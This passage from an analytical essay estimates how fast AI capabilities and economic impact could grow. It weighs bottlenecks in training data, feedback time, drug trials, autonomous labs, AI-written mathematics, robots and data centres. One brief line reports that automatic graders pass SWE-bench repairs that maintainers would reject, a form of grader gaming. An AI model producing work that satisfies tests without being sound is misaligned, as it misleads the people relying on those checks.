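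Tasks also stop being useful once models get good at them. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so buyers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3% and may discard a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on this work, describes a mathematician who writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

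### Records of expert and company work

Developers pay experts to judge results that no program can. Mercor, which supplies these experts, pays them an average of $111 an hour, and its chief executive told reporters that AI labs want three to four times as many as it can provide. He has an interest in saying so, but the pay rates suggest the shortage is real. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 an hour for some physicists.

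However, the supply is growing quickly. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That is about 3.4 times its average pace in 2025. Revenue is only a rough measure of data, but this growth is much closer to that of compute than to that of public text.

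As of 2026, developers also buy the records that companies already have. Two years earlier, Villalobos and colleagues thought private messages were unlikely to be used at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies controlled them. The data broker micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the data of a medium-sized company, according to Inc. Russia, citing *Business Insider*, so the budget would cover between 500 and 10,000 such companies. Besides reselling records, micro1 lends companies an unfinished AI agent and collects their comments on its work. It also builds simulated workplaces from companies' records as they stood on a certain date.

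The best-documented sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Its archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, according to International Business Times UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Google agreed to pay $10 million for the data, or less than two cents a message. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale in November, after Google had agreed to leave out health, drug-testing and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor check that the rest was anonymous. A bill in Washington state would forbid such sales even when the data is anonymous, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026).

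For now, brokers can quickly increase the supply of training data from real work because companies have years of unsold records. Once brokers have bought those, new records will appear only as fast as people do the work, so growth could slow as it did for web text.

### Robot data

To train robots, developers need recordings that link what a robot senses to how it moves and what happens next. Online video lacks most of this information. For example, it can show a hand closing on a cup, but it doesn't record the force. Developers can collect the recordings by having people steer robots by remote control, letting robots practise by themselves, or putting cameras and motion sensors on workers.

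All of these methods collect data in real time, so an hour of recording takes an hour of a person's or machine's time. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record about 58 million hours a year, and doubling that would take another 10,000 robots. The supply of recordings therefore depends on how fast factories can build robots.

Simulation avoids this limit where the simulated physics is good enough. Under30CEO's *AI Acquisitions Heat Up as AMD Buys World Labs for $8.2B* describes a product from the start-up World Labs that generates virtual settings where robots can practise. The price suggests that the chipmaker AMD expects such products to be valuable, but it isn't evidence of how well skills learned in a virtual kitchen carry over to a real one.

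### A minute or six months

Even with plenty of tasks, a model can learn only as fast as results come back. A program might score a bug fix in one minute, while a plan for keeping a firm's customers might take six months to succeed or fail.

| | Result after one minute | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Trials a year, one after another | 525,600 | 2 |
| Trials a year, 1,000 at a time | 525.6 million | 2,000 |
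| Rounds of learning a year | 525,600 | 2 |
| Time for 1,000 rounds | 17 hours | 500 years |

Running a thousand trials at once gives a thousand times more results, but it doesn't make each round of trials any faster. If a round takes six months and the first batch of plans fails because customers hate automated phone calls, the second batch can't use that lesson until the six months are over.

Old company records are worth buying partly because they contain feedback that took years to accumulate. A firm that has changed its customer plan every six months for ten years has already completed 20 rounds of feedback, and a developer can learn from them in an afternoon. But the records show only the results of choices people made, so the developer still has to wait to see how a model's new proposal turns out.

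### How far skills carry over

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that gains from practice on tasks with quick feedback carry over only partly to tasks with slow feedback, so slow feedback still matters.

One seller of training tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. AI labs have shifted their spending towards office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. This is weak evidence that training on code transfers poorly to office work. Labs would have less reason to buy office tasks if it transferred well, but even if training on code had taught a model most of a skill, a lab might still pay $2,000 a task to teach it the rest.

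SWE-bench tests AI on repairing real software. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A repair can pass every test and still be clumsy or hard to maintain. Coding has unusually good tests, so automatic grading will probably miss more problems in management or law.

On the other side, Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks practice on varied checkable tasks leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning. Such strategies should help in many fields. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that trains a model in one field and tests it in another with everything else held constant, so it can't show how large the transfer is.

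### One field at a time

Reed uses these observations to argue against a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He argues that AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at tests of skills such as running a company, but nobody could tell whether it could run one.

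The main premise is that getting good at most things requires practice. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on such text to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Code is the exception, because the text is the work. He guesses that without the internet, reaching the same coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At Mercor's average hourly rate, ten billion hours would cost about $1.1 trillion. Reed thinks most other fields are in roughly the position coding would be in without the internet. He concludes that developers will have to put AI to work in one industry after another to get the data, which takes years.

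AI might learn from far less data. Reed answers that efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. This is a fair point for some tasks, but the market in company records shows that a fair amount of relevant data often does exist. Kim and colleagues found that when they continued a model's training on mathematical text, their methods did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard approach did with 73 billion. A commenter on Reed's essay raised the possibility of "grokking", where a model suddenly begins to generalise after long training, so slow progress up to now might not predict slow progress later.

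People also start new jobs without any data on the work, and learn as they go. Reed doubts that researchers could design an AI that learns this way unless they had a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument, because developers already own environments for software, spreadsheets, shopping and finance, and could hold some back to measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar one. An AI that learned as quickly as a good new employee would need months in each job, and its copies could share what they learned. It would still have to wait for results that take six months to appear.

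A clearer limit of simulation is that a simulated customer behaves as its designer assumes customers do, whereas a copy of a spreadsheet program behaves almost exactly like the original. Reed argues that some information, such as which new product people will buy, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. A developer can't reliably get that information from simulation, however much compute it has, though a rough simulation might still weed out bad ideas before a real trial.

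The strongest reply, which Reed largely shares, is that using AI produces the missing data. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from what their users do. If 100,000 firms tried an AI's customer plans at once, they would produce 200,000 six-month results a year. The easiest industries would come first, and the income and experience from them would help with the next. Progress could then be fast once it started, but its speed would depend on adoption. The usual distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff would become less clear, because firms that were slow to use AI would also slow its improvement.

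### Which shortages would slow takeoff

A shortage of public text affects nearly every ability at once and begins early, so it would mainly delay the first capable systems. It could also strengthen the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of text is enough for a training run of 5e28 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, five years of improvement since 2020 would make that run worth about 1e31 effective FLOP, the lower of Davidson's two training requirements. On this rough calculation, developers would have just enough text if full automation needs 1e31 FLOP, but would run out long before reaching it if it needs 1e36. But some of the efficiency gain came from better data, so the two limits aren't fully independent.

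Shortages of workplace and robot data are more likely to come after AI is very capable in coding and mathematics. They would leave AI strong in some fields but slow to become capable in the rest, which would lengthen capabilities takeoff. Robot data matters to this takeoff because Davidson counts a plumber's second-by-second decisions as cognitive tasks.

The length of the delay to takeoff depends on whether developers can work on many fields at once. Suppose ten fields each need four rounds of six-month trials. Running the trials in all ten fields at once would take two years, slightly more than the 1.7-year median takeoff in Davidson's low-requirement simulations. The total would rise to 20 years if developers worked on one field at a time. Reed's conclusion is closer to the second case, but laboratories already buy data for law, medicine, finance and office work at the same time. A delay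 of a few years therefore seems more likely than one of decades, except in fields where the data has to come from machines that don't exist yet.

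## Experiments that take physical time

*Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) gives 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug. AI can speed up the thinking and the paperwork, but much of the remaining time is spent waiting for living things to react or age, and more compute doesn't speed that up.

In most experimental fields, AI can help researchers choose a hypothesis, design the experiment and analyse the results. It can do much less to make cells grow or patients respond faster. Researchers can sometimes avoid part of the wait. To learn how a battery will behave after ten years, engineers can heat it so that it ages faster, but they then have to show that heat damages it in the same way as time. Scarce instruments also cause delays, such as when physicists have an experiment ready but must wait for a turn on an accelerator.

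A huge speedup on one task may barely shorten the whole project. Buntz reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That is about ten thousand times faster, but saving ten weeks shortens a ten-year project by about 2%.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work as a biologist, tries to estimate how far intelligence alone could speed up science. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would happen in the following 5 to 10 years.

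He starts from the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and science gains little from more thinking once something else is scarce. He lists five things that could hold AI back. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict much further ahead. Laws and people's habits slow progress. Finally, physics sets absolute limits.

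Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because other factors will come to limit science outside AI.

Even so, he guesses that AI would make important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long trial and error. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years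 to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although both mean a speed-up of at least a hundredfold, a single year leaves too little time for successive rounds of experiments, each depending on the last.

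CRISPR is good evidence that more capable researchers could have found one tool sooner. It is weaker evidence about the average discovery, because Amodei chose his examples from the successes, and plenty of ideas may have looked just as promising and then failed in the laboratory. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his company sells AI to scientists, though he is open about the guesswork in it. For medicine, his forecast requires faster clinical trials as well as faster discoveries.

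### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib is one of the first AI-designed drugs to show promising results in patients. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a target (TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring) and then to design a molecule that blocks it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a paper by the drug's developers, reports that going from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further testing took about 18 months. The industry usually needs three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure, which comes from the industry itself.

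After that, a drug goes through safety tests in animals, three phases of trials in people, and a review by regulators. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, and two analytics firms published average durations and success rates for 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Purpose | Average duration | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose, often in healthy volunteers | 2.3 years | 52% |
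| Phase 2 | Look for a benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in a large trial | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Regulators decide whether to allow sales | 1.3 years | 91% |

These stages add up to 10.5 years. Multiplying the four success rates gives about 8%, so companies start human trials of nearly 13 drugs for each one that wins approval.

Rentosertib completed phase 1, including a trial in 78 healthy people, and then an early phase 2 trial in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers in the phase 2 trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average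 of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients.

The trial was small, however, with about 18 patients in each group. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number a trial needs:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference between treatments that the trial should detect, and σ is how much results vary from patient to patient. With 18 patients per group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference at least about as large as σ. The result is encouraging, but a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

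The speed-up is modest too. If the 18-month figure is right, AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years. On a 15-year project, that makes development 1.1 to 1.3 times faster.

### Getting past the limit

Amdahl's law limits how much any single project can be sped up. If 6 of its 10 years can't be shortened, doing everything else instantly makes it 1.67 times faster (10/6). But most drug projects fail, so what matters to patients is how long it takes to get a drug that works.

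Suppose researchers need three attempts, one after another, to produce a successful drug. Each attempt takes ten years: four of thinking and paperwork, five of observing cells, animals and patients, and one of review. In this invented example, every failure comes at the end of an attempt, so failures take more time than they usually do. The changes below are cumulative.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
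|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 1 |
| AI does the thinking and paperwork instantly | 18 years | 1.7 |
| Better drugs cut the attempts from three to two | 12 years | 2.5 |
| Earlier measurements halve the observation time | 7 years | 4.3 |
| Review takes three months | 5.5 years | 5.5 |
| Researchers make both attempts at once | 2.75 years | 10.9 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible, but faster thinking directly provides only a small part of it. The other changes need better drugs, more money and patients, or different rules.

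Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, so better predictions about which drugs work would help most there. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 58%, approvals would also double for the same number of drugs entering trials, even if no trial ran faster. One drug passing phase 2 can't show whether AI has improved the odds, because about three in ten passed anyway.

Running attempts at the same time requires enough patients, who can be hard to find for a rare disease. Researchers also can't use what they learn from the first attempt's failure to design the second.

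The earlier measurements are called surrogate endpoints because they stand in for the result that patients care about. For example, researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see who lives longer. The rentosertib trial used lung capacity as a surrogate, which is partly why 12 weeks could be enough to show something. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, so researchers first have to establish that the surrogate predicts the real result, usually by running long trials.

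Even abolishing review would shorten the average time only from 10.5 years to 9.2, a speed-up of 1.14 times. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But Covid vaccines were unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease that trials produced results within months.

His forecast for medicine requires something close to the last row of the table. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that entered phase 1 on the day powerful AI arrived would win approval more than ten years later, after the end of his 5 to 10 year period. He expects approval to take about one year instead, mainly because AI would find drugs that work much better. Trials today are often large because the drugs' benefits are small. The rule of thumb supports his reasoning, since a drug with twice the effect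 needs only a quarter as many patients.

However, a strong benefit doesn't make a rare side effect easier to find. If a drug harms one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Some harms also take years to appear. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan, but he concedes that researchers might not know within 5 to 10 years whether it had worked.

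### Laboratories run by AI

Robots can remove one kind of delay, the wait for a person to carry out the next experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to lower the cost of cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch.

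An autonomous lab driven by GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, according to R&D World. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the previous best and the yield per litre rose 27%. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when Ginkgo Bioworks announced the result, but the company was already selling the improved mixture.

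The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The 40% figure compares the new mixture with an earlier method, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed beyond what a simpler search might have found with 36,000 robot experiments. The task was also convenient, because the reactions take hours and the test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness. The same robots could do little to speed up a two-year study of ageing mice.

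Anthropic's biology laboratory used AI for an earlier step, finding something worth testing. On 23 September 2026 it announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA, like the one in CRISPR, next to one of these genes. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need weeks or months to do this search.

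Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggested that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody knew what it did. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing".

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said they had found the repeating pattern and its associated protein more than a year earlier. He worried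 that Anthropic had trained later models on the findings the group had shared. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used the group's work. It also notes that Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside the enzyme, not the enzyme. The agents saved weeks or months of searching if Anthropic's account is right, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, the 21 hours don't measure how quickly AI can make such a discovery without help. In either case, finding the pattern was a small part of the work. The Copenhagen group had known of it for more than a year and still hadn't published, although research can go unpublished for many reasons.

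### Mathematics, where nothing has to grow

Mathematicians can test a proof without running experiments on cells or patients. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

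The day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

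Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. AI is shortening this step too. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, had 17 million lines of Lean, but independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

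People are still needed to confirm that the Lean code proves what the paper claims, and to understand why the proof works. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, and another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. A month later, a Cambridge team showed that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that Anders Hansen, who led the team, thought the code probably contained a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. Still, an AI can build on a checked proof before any person understands it, whereas a drug developer has to wait for the results of a trial before treating a molecule as safe.

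### What has to wait

The need for physical experiments barely slows mathematics, much of software, or searches of existing data. It slows chemistry and microbiology somewhat, but robots can run many short experiments a day, and simulation can rule out some bad ideas. The delay is longest where results take years to appear, as with treatments for ageing or materials that must last for decades, and where a rare failure could kill someone.

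This delay mostly slows impact takeoff. An AI that can plan every experiment in a drug programme has automated that cognitive work, even if the trial will take years more. In Davidson's simulations with a low training requirement, the median capabilities takeoff takes 1.7 years, less than the average phase 1 stage. A drug that entered human trials when 20%-AI arrived would probably still be in phase 1 when 100%-AI arrived. Early AI would let such trials start sooner but would not shorten them, so this limit could make AI's impact on medicine slow even if AI arrives early.

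It would hold back the economy as a whole much less, because AI can take over accounting or customer service without any new biology.

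## Building the machines, factories and power supply

Automating accounting and customer service requires few new machines, because the work already happens on computers. For bricklaying, AI systems might design a good robot within days, but a factory still has to make it from motors, gears and chips produced in other factories. These factories all need machine tools and electricity, and any that operate without people also need robots, which are scarce at the start.

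A stock of machines that helps to build itself grows by doubling, so the wait depends on how long each doubling takes and how many it needs:

years needed = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current stock)

Here log2 gives the number of doublings. An eightfold increase takes three, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten.

| Increase in the stock | Doublings | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years | Years if it doubles every eight years |
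|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 53 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The last column is roughly the pace of industrial robots today.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the stock doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. A thousandfold increase would give five billion robots, more than one for every worker in the world. Most of today's robots are arms that repeat a few programmed movements in one place.

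Shipments of humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the year. That would be about three times as many as in 2025, a rate that doubles shipments about every seven and a half months. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported that the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

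The counts are uncertain. For the same half-year, TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. All the sources report fast growth, but TechNode also reports a forecast of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies that the doubling time will lengthen to about 16 months.

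Few of these robots do industrial work yet. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months, and Vedomosti reports that most of their use there was still experimental in the third quarter. Even if the stock of robots doubles very quickly, it won't matter much to the economy until it is hundreds of times larger.

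### A data centre from order to operation

AI itself runs on machines that somebody has to build. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for more computing capacity, depending on what stands in the way:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre, or a power plant for it | 2 to 3 years |
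| A major upgrade of an existing chip plant | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | 4 to 5 years |

A site that draws one gigawatt can run about a million AI chips. If existing chip factories have chips to spare, the chips could arrive before the building is ready. Among the large sites that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images, permits and company statements, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The power plant can be built at the same time as the building, so a developer waits only for whichever takes longer.

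The wait is longer if the chip plants are already full. Upgrading a plant requires equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, that takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and months more to install and tune. AI processors also need memory chips, which are made in other plants, so making more processors doesn't help unless the memory makers can expand too.

Some developers shorten the wait by reusing existing factories and grid connections, though few sites have a grid connection to spare. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days inside a disused appliance factory in Memphis. OpenAI chose a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, for one of its sites. According to Epoch AI, the plant already has a substation connected to the grid. But the site will probably draw no more than 0.3 gigawatts, and Lordstown has since banned further data centres.

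Batteries can help a little where the grid is the problem, because they let a site make better use of its connection, but they don't generate power. Tesla told shareholders in its third-quarter update that data centres were buying its large batteries to smooth out sudden jumps in demand and to meet the rules for connecting to the grid (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026).

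Many planned data centres are delayed. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, says developers had announced over 30 gigawatts of data centres for 2026, but only about 10 gigawatts now look likely to open that year. Some of the other 20 gigawatts were probably never firm plans, so the shortfall overstates the delays caused by construction.

Growth in computing capacity slows when the wait for new sites gets longer as projects get bigger. If every site took three years, developers could order three years ahead, and capacity would double as often as before. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year to the wait, although elsewhere in the article it gives eight months. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would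 fall to about 1.8-fold a year.

On that arithmetic, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of hardware about two years later than the old trend implies. Epoch AI expected a delay of about five years, from around 2030 to around 2035. The other three years or so seem to come from investors, who in Epoch's account wait to see the returns on one step before they pay for the next. That part of the delay could disappear if AI became obviously profitable.

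Growth in the largest sites hadn't slowed by mid-2026. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But this is weak evidence against a later slowdown, because developers ordered those sites when projects were smaller and chip plants had more spare capacity.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis combine AI with cars, which factories already make by the million, so they help show how much of a delay is due to construction. Waymo began giving rides to selected residents of the Phoenix area in 2017, with an employee ready to take the wheel. In October 2020 it opened rides without that employee to the general public there. It did not do the same in San Francisco until 2024, and by late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars across several American cities.

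Waymo spent the first three and a half years mainly on improving the cars' ability to drive themselves. It could have bought more cars at any time, but it couldn't yet trust them to drive alone. After 2020, the other delays are harder to tell apart. Waymo makes a detailed map of each city before starting a service, has to add sensors to cars that other companies build, and needs permission from state regulators.

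Tesla's experience helps separate these causes, because it makes its own cars and doesn't rely on such maps. It began its taxi service in Austin in 2025 and was in seven metropolitan areas by mid-2026, according to Tesla. But by the end of September 2026 its taxis had driven only about 2 million miles in total without supervision, about what 150 American drivers cover in a year. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Since Tesla is behind even though it doesn't need the maps, mapping can't be the main obstacle.

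The supply of vehicles also can't explain Tesla's slow start. Tesla says a shortage of battery packs limits how many cars it can make, but it delivered 486,532 in the third quarter, or more than 5,000 a day, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Half a day's deliveries would equal Waymo's entire fleet in late 2025. In *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of a Tesla call with investors, executives named reliability as the key to expansion. They also complained that rules vary widely between states and cities.

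Permit and capability limits also overlap, because a regulator may withdraw a permit when the technology fails. In October 2023, California suspended the permit of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, and so stopped its service, because a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along the road.

If self-driving software suddenly became good enough everywhere, taxi fleets could grow quickly without larger factories. Tesla alone delivers a million cars in about six months, whereas growing from 2,500 taxis to a million by doubling once a year would take 8.6 years. Tesla's unsupervised miles grew eightfold in the third quarter of 2026, from a very small base, which shows how fast a service can expand once a company trusts its software.

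### The case for an industrial explosion

Most of what AI might build is less convenient than a taxi, but in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar still expect fast physical growth. They describe three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the physical work and build more robots, and eventually microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks. Nobody has built such microscopic machines, and the case for them relies partly on a comparison with living things, so the argument about the first decade depends on workers and ordinary robots.

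Human workers are already available, and AI could guide them through unfamiliar physical work. For example, an office worker with a camera and an earpiece could wire a switchboard if an AI watched every step and told her what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar think such AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold increase in three years would require output to double about every 11 months.

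A tenfold rise in output seems too optimistic without a lot of new equipment. Suppose AI puts so many office workers out of a job that the number of people doing physical work doubles, and suppose good instructions also double what each of them produces. Output then rises fourfold if there are enough machines for everyone. The remaining factor of 2.5 would have to come from running factories at night and building more of them. Even the fourfold rise would be difficult, because existing equipment limits output. Still, people could speed up the early stage a lot, when robots are scarcest. They could assemble the first robot factories under AI direction, and training electricians in weeks rather than years would remove one cause of delay at data centres.

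#### Converting existing factories

Factories can also change what they make. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would stop making two of its car models in Fremont, California, and use the space to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. The last of those cars left the line in early May, and Tesla reported on 21 October that the robots were in production. The conversion took about five and a half months, far less time than building a new factory would take.

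Output rises much more slowly than that suggests. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September, but the hands broke and suppliers couldn't keep up. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits output, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). The hands, which use custom gears, are the hardest to make. A car company can buy windows and mirrors from existing suppliers, but Elon Musk told investors that Optimus had no supply chain, according to Tesla.

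Musk wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, which is a fifth of the number of industrial robots in the world. If "several hundred" means 400 a week, production would have to rise fiftyfold in about 15 months, doubling roughly every 11 weeks. World production of humanoids was doubling about every seven months. A single new factory can grow faster than an industry because it can quickly raise output on a production line that is running below capacity. But Musk expects a slow start, with no deliveries to other companies until around the end of 2027.

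#### Robots that build robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast robots could multiply. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that it could also run robots because remote work already demands spatial reasoning and real-time control. He then uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on each industry's buildings and equipment.

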